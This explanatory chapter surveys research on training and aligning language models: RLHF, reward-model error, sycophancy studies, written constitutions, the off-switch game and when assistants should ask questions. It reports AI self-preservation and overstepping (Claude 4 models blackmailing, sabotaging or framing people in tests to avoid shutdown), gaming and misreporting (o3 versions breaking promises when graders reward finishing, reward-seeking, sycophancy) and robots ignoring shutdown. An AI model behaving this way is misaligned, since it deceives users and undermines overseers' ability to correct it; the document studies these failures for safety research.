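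Models do much worse in a task where the speakers know different things. In *Flout at Your Own Risk* (VanderHoeven, Nath and Krishnaswamy, 2026), language models built structures from simulated Lego blocks. Three models acted as directors, each seeing the target structure from a different side. A fourth, the builder, had to work out from their messages which blocks to place. They had 20 turns, and some games began with part of the structure already built.

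A single GPT-5.4-mini builder that could see all three views finished with 93.4% of the structure correct, a gain of 63.5 percentage points from the start of the game. When copies of the same model filled all four roles and could still see every view, the gain fell to 16.1 points. For GPT-4.1-mini, an older model, the gain fell similarly, from 62.4 to 10.1 points. Talking to one another thus seems to have caused most of the difficulty, since no model had private information in these games. But the comparison isn't entirely fair, because the lone builder also received a list of three legal moves every turn.

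With separate views, the groups made even less progress. The table shows the gain in percentage points when GPT-4.1-mini was the builder and could use a tool that estimated how much each suggested move would help:

| Instruction to the builder | GPT-4.1-mini directors | GPT-5.4-mini directors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8 | 7.9 |
| Take messages at face value | 6.4 | 5.9 |
| Consider what the directors mean | 8.7 | 8.4 |

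Asking the builder to consider what the directors meant helped when the directors were GPT-4.1-mini (p ≈ 0.05) but made no clear difference when they were GPT-5.4-mini. VanderHoeven and colleagues suggest that the newer model's messages are clear enough for a literal listener. Without the tool, the same prompt did not help with either director model. Since the tool's estimates depend on the target structure, they may also have given the builder information that an ordinary listener wouldn't have.

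The researchers also examined which faults in the messages did the most harm. They used Grice's four maxims, under which speakers should be truthful, relevant, clear and neither too brief nor too long. False and irrelevant messages were the most harmful and often led to moves that failed outright. Wordy messages were less harmful, and giving two instructions at once had almost no effect. These were small models, and stronger ones may well coordinate better. But the pattern is plausible for human speakers too. A good listener can often work out what a vague request means, but has no reason to doubt a clear statement of the wrong preference.

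## Ratings and written principles in the training of language models

A company that trains a language model for millions of people can't infer a reward function from each of them, so it usually asks a much smaller group of raters which of two answers is better and trains the model to give the kind of answer they prefer. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The raters can convey what they want from the model only through these choices, each of which carries at most one bit of information.

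### From comparisons to a reward

Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, describe the standard process:

1. Developers train a base model to predict the next word, or part of a word, in a huge collection of text.
2. They train it further on demonstrations, which are prompts paired with good answers. This is supervised fine-tuning (SFT).
3. Raters compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and developers fit a reward model to their choices.
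4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that its answers score highly with the reward model.

Step 3 normally uses the Bradley-Terry model, in which raters prefer answer a to answer b with probability

P(a over b) = exp(r(a)) / [exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b))]

This is reward-rational choice with two options and beta = 1. Solving for the difference in reward gives

r(a) − r(b) = ln[P / (1 − P)]

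Suppose someone asks a model for the notice period in a contract that doesn't state one. Answer a says "30 days", which the model has made up, and answer b says that the contract gives no period. Raters who haven't read the contract find answer a more helpful and prefer it 75% of the time. Its reward is then higher than b's by ln(0.75 / 0.25) = ln 3, or about 1.1. The raters prefer answer a only because they can't see the error, so in step 4 the language model gets 1.1 more reward for making up a notice period than for saying that the contract gives none.

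In step 4, developers also penalise the model for moving too far from its starting point, to preserve its general abilities. They measure the distance with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models' probabilities, and maximise

average reward − lambda × KL divergence

where lambda sets the strength of the penalty. The best solution multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by exp(reward / lambda), then rescales the results to sum to 1. If the starting model gives the two answers about the contract equally often, the trained model does this:

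| lambda | Odds of the invented answer | How often the model gives it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| 0.5 | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| 0.25 | 81 to 1 | 99% |

A quarter of the raters' choices went to the honest answer, but with a weak penalty it almost disappears.

### What a comparison leaves out

A rater who prefers an answer because it is accurate makes the same choice as one who prefers it because it is polite. *Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity* (2026) suggests that losing this distinction is one source of sycophancy, the tendency to endorse a user's view even when it conflicts with the facts or good judgement. If raters dislike some answers for being wrong and others for being uncomfortable to read, the reward model does not distinguish the two complaints. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that no amount of preference data can separate them.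 Both papers offer arguments rather than experiments, and the second paper's claim holds only for more data of the same kind. A thousand more raters who haven't read the contract would only make the estimate of 1.1 more precise, whereas raters with the contract in front of them would choose differently.

Comparisons also hide disagreement among raters. If 75% of choices favour an answer, each rater may choose it three times out of four, or three quarters of raters may always choose it and the rest never. The Bradley-Terry model infers the strength of a preference from how often people express it, so it scores the answer 1.1 higher than the alternative in both cases. Suppose most people slightly prefer a recipe without a nut warning, while a minority with allergies badly need the warning. A reward model trained on their choices would favour the shorter recipe, and its scores would not show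 that the two groups disagree, which is a separate problem from deciding whose judgement should prevail.

A single score also doesn't show how much evidence supports it. Whether raters choose one answer three times out of four or 750 times out of 1,000, the implied difference in score is 1.1. If every rate of preference is assumed to be equally likely at the start, the chance that most raters would prefer the other answer is 19% after four choices and almost zero after 1,000. A machine in an assistance game would keep track of this uncertainty, whereas standard RLHF trains the language model as if both scores were exact.

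The raters also judge an answer before anyone has acted on it, so they can report whether they approve of the advice but not whether following it would help the user.

### Optimising an imperfect reward model

How much harm these errors do depends on how hard developers optimise. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove that the largest possible gain in average reward is exactly

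lambda × [KL(base, trained) + KL(trained, base)]

where the two terms measure the divergence between the models in each direction. In the contract example with lambda = 1, the terms add up to 0.27. This matches a direct calculation, since the model moves from giving the higher-scoring answer half the time to giving it three quarters of the time, and 0.25 × 1.1 is 0.27. No training method can achieve more without moving further from the base model. Monteiro Paes and colleagues also show how to estimate the limit before any training, from the base model's answers and their scores.

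The researchers compared common methods with this limit on two tasks, safety and summarisation. Generating several answers and keeping the one that scored highest came close to the limit. Two standard reinforcement learning algorithms fell well short, as did direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. They conclude that developers need better algorithms.

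That would help only as far as the reward model is right. Suppose raters who had read the contract would have preferred the honest answer by the same 1.1. Training that gains 0.27 according to the reward model would then lose 0.27 by their standard, and a better algorithm would produce that loss more efficiently. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that the gap between training on the true reward and training on an imperfect one grows exponentially as the error grows and as lambda shrinks. The contract table shows why, since an error of 1.1 multiplies the odds of the bad answer by 3 when lambda is 1 and by 81 when lambda is 0.25.

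Developers commonly average several reward models as a precaution. This provably works if the models' errors are unbiased, because the errors cancel as developers add models. It fails if the models share their errors. For example, if raters judge answers about a contract they never read, five reward models fitted to their ratings would all overrate an invented answer.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training makes a model agree more with users' false beliefs. With light optimisation, agreement increases if agreeing answers score higher on average than correcting ones. With heavier optimisation, the average can be a poor predictor because a few answers with very high scores dominate. Suppose half of a model's answers correct the user and all score 1. The other half agree with the user, and of these the most charming tenth score 3 and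 the rest score 0, for an average of only 0.3. Light optimisation (lambda = 2) reduces agreement from 50% to 45%, while heavier optimisation (lambda = 0.5) raises it from 50% to 85%.

The effect is small if the base model almost always gives the same kind of answer, since there is little to amplify. Shapira and colleagues found in experiments with several models and datasets that reward models often favoured agreement, and that this changed the trained models' behaviour in every set-up they tried. They also derived the smallest penalty on agreement that stops training from increasing sycophancy, though this penalty doesn't remove the sycophancy the base model already had.

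### Evidence on sycophancy

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model excessively flattering. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts this episode and describes earlier work by Sharma and colleagues on a public set of human comparisons from Anthropic. Raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, and optimising for a model of such preferences sometimes made answers less truthful.

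In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. The researchers also had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. The sycophantic model raised people's conviction that they were right by about 25% and reduced their willingness to repair the relationship by about 10%, yet people rated its answers as better and were more inclined to use it again. Some of them may have been in the right, so less willingness to apologise isn't always a harm. Either way, training on their ratings would have rewarded the sycophantic model.

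A larger experiment gives a more reassuring result. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people ten decisions each, from a set of 30 that included investing, sharing money and forecasting the stock market. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then talked to a language model before deciding. The model raised 63% more arguments for the person's leaning than against it. Even so, people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together after talking to the model than those who had no conversation. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had predicted the opposite.

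Cheng and colleagues compared a sycophantic model with a more honest one, while Conlon and Schwardmann mainly compared AI advice with no advice. When Conlon and Schwardmann made their model more sycophantic, it also left people closer to their initial leanings, though no further apart than people without advice. Sycophantic advice can therefore be worse than honest advice and still be better than none. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users expect some flattery and discount it, much as a pragmatic listener would. Someone whose friend praises every haircut learns little from the praise but a lot from a moment's hesitation. This explanation fits their finding that AI advice moved frequent users of AI further from their initial leanings than it moved occasional users.

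They also found that participants considered the more sycophantic version less useful and enjoyed it less. Responses to opening messages from 102 other models showed no upward trend in sycophancy over time. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) found that the average sycophancy score of Google's Gemini models rose from 1.43 in generation 2.0 to 1.83 in generation 2.5, then fell to 1.48 in generation 3.0. Evidently, newer models are not necessarily more or less sycophantic than older ones.

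Reducing sycophancy can also make a model less sensitive to a user's feelings. Someone who believes the earth is flat may say that their friends have just humiliated them for it. A good answer would say that the earth is round and also take the humiliation seriously. In *FIGS* (September 2026), Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues scored these two qualities separately in conversations where a simulated user kept pressing its case over five messages. The eight widely used models they tested tended to give in under sustained pressure. When instructed to put accuracy first, the models became cold and dismissive. The test probably exaggerates how often such failures occur in ordinary conversation, because the researchers built two versions of each scenario and, where only one caused a separate DeepSeek model to fail, kept that one.

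### When a model aims at the grader

A sycophantic model may only have learned a habit of agreeing. More worryingly, it may have learned to work out what its grader rewards and to act on that, which researchers call reward-seeking. The grader may be a reward model, an automatic test or a monitor. A reward-seeking model pursues approval itself, whereas a machine in an assistance game treats approval as evidence about what people want.

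A model disposed to help users is hard to tell apart from one disposed to seek a high score, because they behave identically whenever the grader rewards helpful behaviour. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two by giving two copies of the same model opposite beliefs about what graders and users prefer. They trained each copy on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In the first copy's documents, the grader preferred double quotation marks in computer code and users preferred single ones, while in the second copy's documents these preferences were reversed. If the first copy then uses double quotation marks in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the difference of 50 percentage points measures how much the model favours the grader's preferences over the users'.

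It matters that the grader's preferences conflict with someone else's, because a model that learns only that the grader likes double quotation marks may infer that users like them too, and use them to help users. The researchers put the information in training documents because a model that reads it in a prompt may suspect that it is being tested.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* applies the method to four versions of OpenAI's 2025 model o3, taken from different stages of a single training run without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. Their choices changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader. The paper reports that the trend was clear in two of the four main tests and weaker or mixed in the other two.

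A further experiment concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then found that it needed the tool to finish the task. One copy had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other copy had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each broke its promise:

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty |
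|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version kept its promise more often than the early one when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, so an ordinary honesty test might have recorded an improvement. A second test, in which the model was pressured to falsify reports, showed the same pattern.

Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models they had trained to please a particular party. On short programming tasks it identified the right party every time, but on three other tests it made the user-pleasing model look slightly inclined towards the grader, which they attribute to weak training of that model. The o3 results also concern reinforcement learning focused on capabilities, and the grader in the documents was an automatic code grader, so the results don't show that human ratings have the same effect. The incentive is similar,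 though, since predicting the grader can raise reward whether the grader is a program or a model of human approval. Reward-seeking is also hard to train away, because punishing a reward-seeking model for a lie may teach it only that this grader punishes lies.

### A reward learned from demonstrations

One alternative to ratings is to infer the reward from good answers, as in IRL. Supervised fine-tuning also uses good answers, but it teaches a model to reproduce them without stating what made them good. PARED, a method from Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, derives an explicit reward:

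1. It reduces each answer to eight numbers, which cover its helpfulness, harmlessness, mix of topics and length. Another language model supplies the first two.
2. It fits a simple classifier that uses these numbers to tell the demonstrations from the model's own answers.
3. It rewards an answer with the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to its being a demonstration. An answer with a probability of 80% earns −0.22, and one with 20% earns −1.61.
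4. It trains the model on this reward, and keeps refitting the classifier as the model's answers change.

Wiliński and colleagues tested PARED on Qwen2.5-3B, a small model from 2024, with separate demonstrations for adults and children. The table shows how often a judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's, leaving out ties:

| Training | 4,000 demonstrations | 500 demonstrations |
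|---|---|---|
| SFT alone | 79.0% | 57.9% |
| PARED alone | 72.1% | 64.6% |
| SFT, then PARED | 85.8% | 65.5% |
| SFT, then DPO | 82.0% | – |
| SFT, then maximising helpfulness and harmlessness scores | 73.8% | – |

In the last row, maximising the helpfulness and harmlessness scores made the model worse than fine-tuning alone, while learning how much of each quality the demonstrations contained made it better. PARED's classifier can learn, for instance, that a medium length is best, whereas a simpler reward might favour ever longer answers. PARED's advantage over DPO is less certain because the margins of error overlap.

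Despite the paper's title, GPT-5.1 wrote the demonstrations in this experiment and another language model judged the results, so the experiment shows that one model can learn from another's example. PARED preserves some of the reasons that comparisons lose, since anyone can inspect how much each feature contributes to the reward. But the designers choose the features, and none of the eight directly records whether a statement is true. The invented notice period would lower the reward only if the model that scores helpfulness detected the error. Like other IRL methods, PARED assumes that its demonstrators behave well, so it rewards responses that resemble theirs even when the resemblance includes bad habits.

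### Putting values in writing

Developers can also state in writing the values they want their models to have. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution are long documents that describe how the companies' models should behave. *Claude's Constitution* states that it is the final authority on what Anthropic intends for its Claude models and that its content directly shapes their behaviour.

A written constitution affects a model through training data, since merely making the document available to the model has no effect. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes three stages at Anthropic. Developers first train the model on synthetic documents that discuss the constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave well, just as they trained it on ordinary text. They then fine-tune it on conversations that show how to apply the constitution to hard questions. Finally,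 they use reinforcement learning in a wide range of situations.

The researchers wanted to reduce misbehaviour they had found in Claude 4 models in 2025. In fictional scenarios, these models sometimes blackmailed an engineer, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime to reach a goal or avoid being shut down. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well reduced the average rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Selecting examples with the preference model that Anthropic used for RLHF worked even less well, apparently because that model was a poor judge of such situations. When the examples also explained the values behind the assistant's choice, the rate fell to about 3%.

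The difference resembles that between instructions and descriptions. A refusal to blackmail someone shows what to do in one situation, while the reason for refusing also applies to others. Kutasov and colleagues found further support for this by training on conversations in which a user, rather than the model, faced an ethical dilemma and asked for advice. Claude drafted each answer, then rewrote it while referring to the relevant part of the constitution. This training lowered the rate to about 1%, using roughly one twenty-eighth as much text as a larger set of direct examples had needed. Without the rewriting step, the rate was 19%.

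Training on documents and stories alone also helped, even though none of the stories targeted the test scenarios. In one experiment, a large set of these texts cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. In smaller experiments, the improvement persisted through later reinforcement learning on harmlessness.

### How far written values carry

Training on the test itself was much less reliable. It lowered the measured rate of misbehaviour, but the model did no better in a broader automated assessment. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained partly on scenarios like those in the test, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations unlike its training, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on such test-like scenarios.

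Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) describe a method called model spec midtraining, in which a model reads synthetic documents about its specification after its general training and before it sees any demonstrations of good behaviour. They show that two models can then receive identical demonstrations and adopt different values, depending on which specification they read about. This is a practical case of the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann describe, in which the same behaviour fits many reward functions. An assistant that refuses to alter a record may do so because it values honesty or because it values following company rules. The documents make one interpretation more likely before the demonstrations begin, whether the specification is good or bad.

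Even a good specification can have unplanned effects. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution and trained models on one value at a time. They then measured how each model's behaviour changed on the other values, using 11,188 scenarios in which two values conflict. Suppose a model acts honestly in 60% of the conflicts that involve honesty. If training it on empathy raises this to 70%, the score is 0.25, because the model has closed a quarter of the gap to 100%. If the figure instead falls to 45%, the score is −0.25, because the model has lost a quarter of the original 60%.

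Liu and colleagues tried to predict these scores before training. Similarity between the written descriptions of two values was almost useless as a predictor, with a rank correlation of 0.05. Similarity between a model's internal activity when it acted on each value did much better, at 0.45, but still left most of the variation unexplained. So two values with similar descriptions may push a model in different directions, and vice versa. The low figure comes from a simple automatic comparison of short texts, and an expert who read the whole constitution might do better. The models were also fairly small, and real developers train on many values together.

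### Shared values or their appearance

There is a good case that these methods work in ordinary use. Zeng and colleagues note that after RLHF, language models generally follow instructions well and can avoid toxic answers. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants answered objective questions more accurately after talking to a sycophantic model than without one. Claude Opus 4.5 never misbehaved in Anthropic's blackmail, sabotage and framing tests, and Anthropic has used the methods in *Teaching Claude Why* on every model it has released since. Models that answered open questions about the constitution well also tended to blackmail less, which suggests they had learned more than how to recite it.

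The opposing case is that training selects for answers that look right to a grader, which a model could supply without sharing the values behind them. A written constitution doesn't remove this possibility, because developers still need some grader to decide whether an answer complies. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's own reports that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, and that Claude Fable 5 increasingly kept track of whether its training environment was exploitable. A model must be aware of a grader to work for its approval, but awareness alone doesn't show that it is doing so. Kutasov and colleagues also found that models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe, a gap that remained even in Opus 4.5. Anthropic concedes in the constitution that Claude's behaviour might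 not always live up to it.

The distinction may hardly matter to someone who wants help with a contract, provided that the grader could have spotted an invented notice period. It matters more when nobody can check a model's work, or when the model comes to believe that nobody will. More tests of the usual kind can't settle the question, because a model that works for the grader would also pass them. Tests unlike anything in training are better evidence, so the results with advice and stories count for more than the results from training on the test. The promise-keeping experiment is more direct still, but Højmark and colleagues ran it on versions of o3 without safety training. If a model trained on a constitution kept its promises equally often whichever behaviour it thought the grader rewarded, that would be much stronger evidence that it had learned to value honesty.

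## When a machine should ask and when it should act

Standard RLHF rewards a language model for answers that raters like, so it gives the model little reason to find out what a user meant. A machine that is uncertain about the goal has a reason to ask, because the reply may change what it does. In the block-building task, for example, the literal robot would have learned which shape the person wanted by asking one question. But questions take up people's time, and some mistakes are easier to correct than to prevent.

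### What a question is worth

The value of information is how much better a decision is expected to turn out if you learn something before making it. Suppose a user asks an assistant for a quarterly report, and the assistant thinks there is a 0.7 probability that the user means calendar quarters and a 0.3 probability that they mean the company's fiscal quarters. The right report is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. If the assistant acts at once, it chooses calendar quarters, for an expected value of 0.7. If it asks first and the user answers correctly, the value is 1 − c, where c is the value lost by asking. The answer is therefore worth 0.3, and the assistant should ask if c is less than that.

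This assumes that the first report is final. If the user can correct a wrong report at a cost of k, acting at once yields

0.7 + 0.3 × (1 − k) = 1 − 0.3k

and asking pays only if c is below 0.3k. With k = 0.2, the question has to cost less than 0.06. The limit is so low because the user would have to answer the question every time but make the correction only 30% of the time.

Both limits depend on the user. If a user notices only half of the wrong reports, the other half go uncorrected, and acting at once yields 0.85 − 0.15k. With k = 0.2, asking is then worthwhile as long as the inconvenience of the question is at most 0.18, three times the earlier limit. Users may also give wrong answers. If they name the right kind of quarter 90% of the time, the question is worth 0.2. If they do so only 70% of the time, it is worth nothing, because the assistant would be right just as often without asking.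 If they are right only 60% of the time, an assistant that trusts their answers does worse than one that never asks.

The general formula for the value of a question is

average over the possible answers of (the best expected reward after that answer) − the best expected reward now

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to decide when a language model should ask. One test mixes two guessing games, in which naming the right animal earns 1 point and making the right medical diagnosis earns 10. Suppose the model is 70% sure in both games and one question would reveal the answer. The question is worth 0.3 points for the animal and 3 for the diagnosis, so if asking deducts 0.5 points, the model should ask only about the diagnosis. A rule that asks whenever confidence falls below a fixed threshold would treat both games the same.

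Across four tasks and several penalties for asking a question, the formula matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 comparisons. It needed no tuning, but someone still has to decide how much a diagnosis and a minute of the user's time are worth.

### Uncertainty that makes no difference

A common alternative is to ask whichever question removes the most uncertainty, measured in bits. In the report example, asking about the quarters removes 0.88 bits. Suppose the assistant also doesn't know which of eight managers will read the report, but would write the same report for any of them. Asking for the manager's name removes 3 bits, so a machine that maximises information would ask for the name first. But that question has no value, because no answer would change the report.

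*CLAIM* (2026) partly avoids this problem by measuring uncertainty about the answer a model will give. Uncertainty about the managers then no longer counts, since the report is the same for all of them. But this measure ignores how much each difference matters. If the user is equally likely to want or not want an appendix that hardly anyone will read, asking about it removes a full bit of uncertainty and still scores higher than asking about the quarters.

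*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) describes a training method that scores a question by comparing the probability that a fixed model gives to the correct answer with and without the user's reply. A reply about the managers would not raise this probability, so the question would score zero. The method needs training examples with known correct answers, which are easier to collect for factual questions than for people's preferences.

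### Why a machine would let someone stop it

Waiting for approval can be valuable for the same reason as asking. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that can carry out a plan at once, switch itself off, or announce the plan and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. Switching off has a value of 0, whether the robot or the human does it.

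Suppose the robot thinks the plan is worth 2 to the human with probability 0.7 and −3 with probability 0.3. Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 3 = 0.5. If the human knows the plan's value and never makes mistakes, waiting is worth 0.7 × 2 = 1.4, because the human stops the robot only when the plan is bad, and a stopped plan is worth 0. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is never worse with such a human, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad. A robot that treats its reward function as certain has no such reason to wait, since it learns nothing about the reward from the human's decision.

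The result changes when the human makes mistakes. Suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, whatever the plan is worth. Waiting is then worth 1.4 − 2.3e, which beats acting at once if e is below 39%. If the robot is 99% sure that the plan is good, it should wait only if e is below 1.5%. A robot that is completely sure should bypass anyone who ever makes a mistake. This is sometimes right. The paper gives the example of a car driving a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch. But an overconfident robot would also bypass a competent adult.

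If the robot's belief about the plan's value follows a normal distribution, its incentive to wait is

variance × S − |mean| × P(correction)

Here S is the average rate at which the human's probability of approving rises with the plan's value, and P(correction) is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The incentive is stronger when the robot is more uncertain and weaker when the human's decisions have little to do with the plan's value. In simulations, however, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Adding more uncertainty made it less useful, especially when it had many options, so designers can't simply maximize uncertainty.

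A correction is also evidence. When someone stops the robot, it should lower its estimate of similar plans, but it can do this only if it already considered that those plans might be bad. A robot that believes every plan has a positive value of either 1 or 2 has to treat each use of the off switch as a human error, however often people press it. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) shows that a robot with a wrong reward model or a wrong initial belief may ignore a shutdown command for this kind of reason. *Human Control* (2023) proves that a machine in an assistance game will shut down when asked under certain conditions, including that people never request an unnecessary shutdown and that the machine knows what they have observed.

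The off-switch result also assumes that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about the plan. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, consult those sources and then decide for itself.

### When an answer comes too late

In a long task, an answer is worth less once the machine has acted on a wrong guess. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured this by removing a piece of information from each request and supplying it at a set point during the work. The table gives their results for a set of tool-use tasks, as the probability that at least one of three attempts succeeds:

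| When the information arrived | What to produce | Which data to use |
|---|---|---|
| In the original request | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| 10% of the way through | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| 30% | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| 50% | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| 70% | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| 90% | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.33 |

The value of learning what to produce fell from 0.38 at the 10% point to 0.10 at the 30% point. Information about the data stayed useful for longer, perhaps because models could find some of it themselves, but it seemed to do harm near the end. Some of these averages are based on only a handful of tasks, and the pattern doesn't always hold. In code repair, supplying a missing rule at the 90% point still raised the success rate from 0.56 to 0.68.

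Gulati and colleagues let three models from late 2025 ask questions whenever they chose, in 100 sessions of office work each. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of the sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. In the sessions where they asked, GPT-5.2's first question came 43% of the way through on average and Claude's came 50% of the way through, which is too late to help much if the model has misunderstood what to produce.

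### Simulating the answer before asking

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) combines the value of information with assistance games. In its conversational assistance game, the state includes everything said so far, and the players' actions include requests, questions, answers and corrections. The hidden theta is an ordinary-language description of what the user wants. Both players receive the value of the final result minus a penalty for the messages.

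Solving this game exactly is impractical, so their method, REVOIR, looks only one exchange ahead. It needs no training. Suppose a user asks who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, which could mean the 1947 film or the 1994 remake. REVOIR then does the following:

1. A language model lists five things the user might mean and scores how well each fits the conversation. The scores, rescaled to add up to 1, serve as its belief.
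2. The model drafts an answer and estimates how well it would satisfy each of the five possible users. The weighted average is the value of answering now. If users can correct the answer, REVOIR also simulates their corrections and adds the expected benefit.
3. The model writes five possible questions. For each one, it simulates every possible user's reply, updates its belief and estimates how good its next answer would be.
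4. If the best question is worth more than answering now, after costs, REVOIR asks it. Otherwise it answers.

Because REVOIR looks only one exchange ahead, it may undervalue a question that is useful only in combination with a second one.

In the first test, an assistant carried out kitchen tasks, such as making an omelette, in a text simulation. Its users had preferences they hadn't mentioned, such as non-dairy milk. All the methods used Llama-3.1-70B, a model from 2024. The table shows the share of preferences each method satisfied. Familiar users are those whose preferences appeared in the training data or in REVOIR's examples.

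| Method | Familiar users | New users | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 27.5% | 28.6% | 0 |
| Ordinary step-by-step reasoning | 36.1% | 36.8% | about 2 |
| Fine-tuned to ask | 44.1% | 42.9% | about 10 |
| Always asks | 52.1% | 50.8% | about 22 |
| REVOIR, no examples | 51.5% | 49.5% | about 2 |
| REVOIR, with examples | 58.8% | 56.0% | about 2 |
| Knows every preference | 65.5% | 65.5% | 0 |

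REVOIR with examples satisfied 13 to 15 percentage points more of the preferences than the fine-tuned model, while asking about a fifth as many questions. Part of this gain comes from tracking the probability of each preference separately, as these versions of REVOIR did, rather than from weighing questions against actions. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues had it weigh complete lists of preferences instead, its score without examples fell to between 33% and 36%, no better than ordinary reasoning. The same rule for asking is evidently of little use if the machine estimates the person's preferences poorly.

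In the second test, the assistants answered ambiguous factual questions, and a language model scored the answers from 0 to 1. The next table shows results for the small model Llama-3.1-8B, first when its answer ended the conversation and then when users could correct it:

| Method | Score, answer final | Questions | Score, corrections allowed | Questions + corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVOIR | 0.54 | 1.9 | 0.56 | 1.0 + 1.2 |
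| Same method, maximising information | 0.53 | 2.0 | 0.56 | 2.2 + 1.4 |
| Ordinary reasoning | 0.54 | 3.8 | 0.57 | 4.5 + 0.6 |
| Asks until confident | 0.52 | 3.9 | 0.54 | 9.9 + 2.0 |

The scores hardly differ, so REVOIR's main advantage here was taking up less of the user's time. It was also the only method that asked less when users could correct mistakes, in line with the 0.3k rule. With larger models, it gave better answers than ordinary reasoning did.

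A model can sometimes avoid choosing between asking and guessing by giving an answer for each possible meaning of a question. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite often did this when it answered directly, for example by listing everyone who had played Santa in the various versions of a film. Above minimal reasoning effort, its direct answers scored higher than any method that asked questions, partly because the scoring didn't penalise length. This works for a question about a film, but not for a task like cooking an omelette, where the assistant has to choose one kind of milk.

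### More reasoning, fewer questions

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that ordinary reasoning models generally asked for fewer clarifications as their reasoning effort increased, although we might expect longer thinking to help a model notice ambiguity. GPT-5.4-mini asked very little at anything above low effort, and its answers did not improve consistently. The models seem to have used the extra reasoning to refine an answer to their own interpretation of the question. A likely explanation from *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) is that developers mainly train language models to answer questions, not to judge when to ask one. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared small models, so the strongest models may behave differently.

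The users in both tests were simulated too. In the factual test, GPT-4o-mini played a user who knew exactly what they meant and could say so in a sentence. Nine people checked some of these conversations and agreed with the simulation in 72 of 89 cases about whether the final answer would satisfy the user. People would have accepted 10 of the 18 answers the simulated user rejected, so the simulation could make corrections look more common than they would be with real users.

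Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also tested REVOIR with a user who brushed off a fifth of the questions with replies such as "Just go with your best guess," and it still did well. But this user only withheld information. A user who confidently gives wrong answers is a harder test, because a wrong answer can leave the assistant worse off than if it had never asked.

### Building a house without seeing the plan

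REVOIR fits the assistance game around an existing language model. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) instead trains an assistant from scratch by having it play such a game. A person builds a house in a version of Minecraft, a video game made of blocks, and sees the finished design as a transparent blueprint. The assistant can't see the blueprint and has to infer the design from what the person builds and breaks. Each correct placement or removal of a block by either of them earns 1 point, and each mistake loses 1. There are more than 10^400 possible designs, whereas earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals.

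A standard reinforcement learning algorithm learned to do almost nothing, because most of its early attempts to place blocks were wrong and lost points. AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from deciding what to do. Its neural network outputs promising moves for the assistant, the total reward the assistant can expect, the probability of each block type at every position in the finished house, and the person's likely next action. A search procedure adapted from AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go, uses these outputs to simulate the assistant's moves. For each move, it samples the person's response and averages the reward over the possible house designs.

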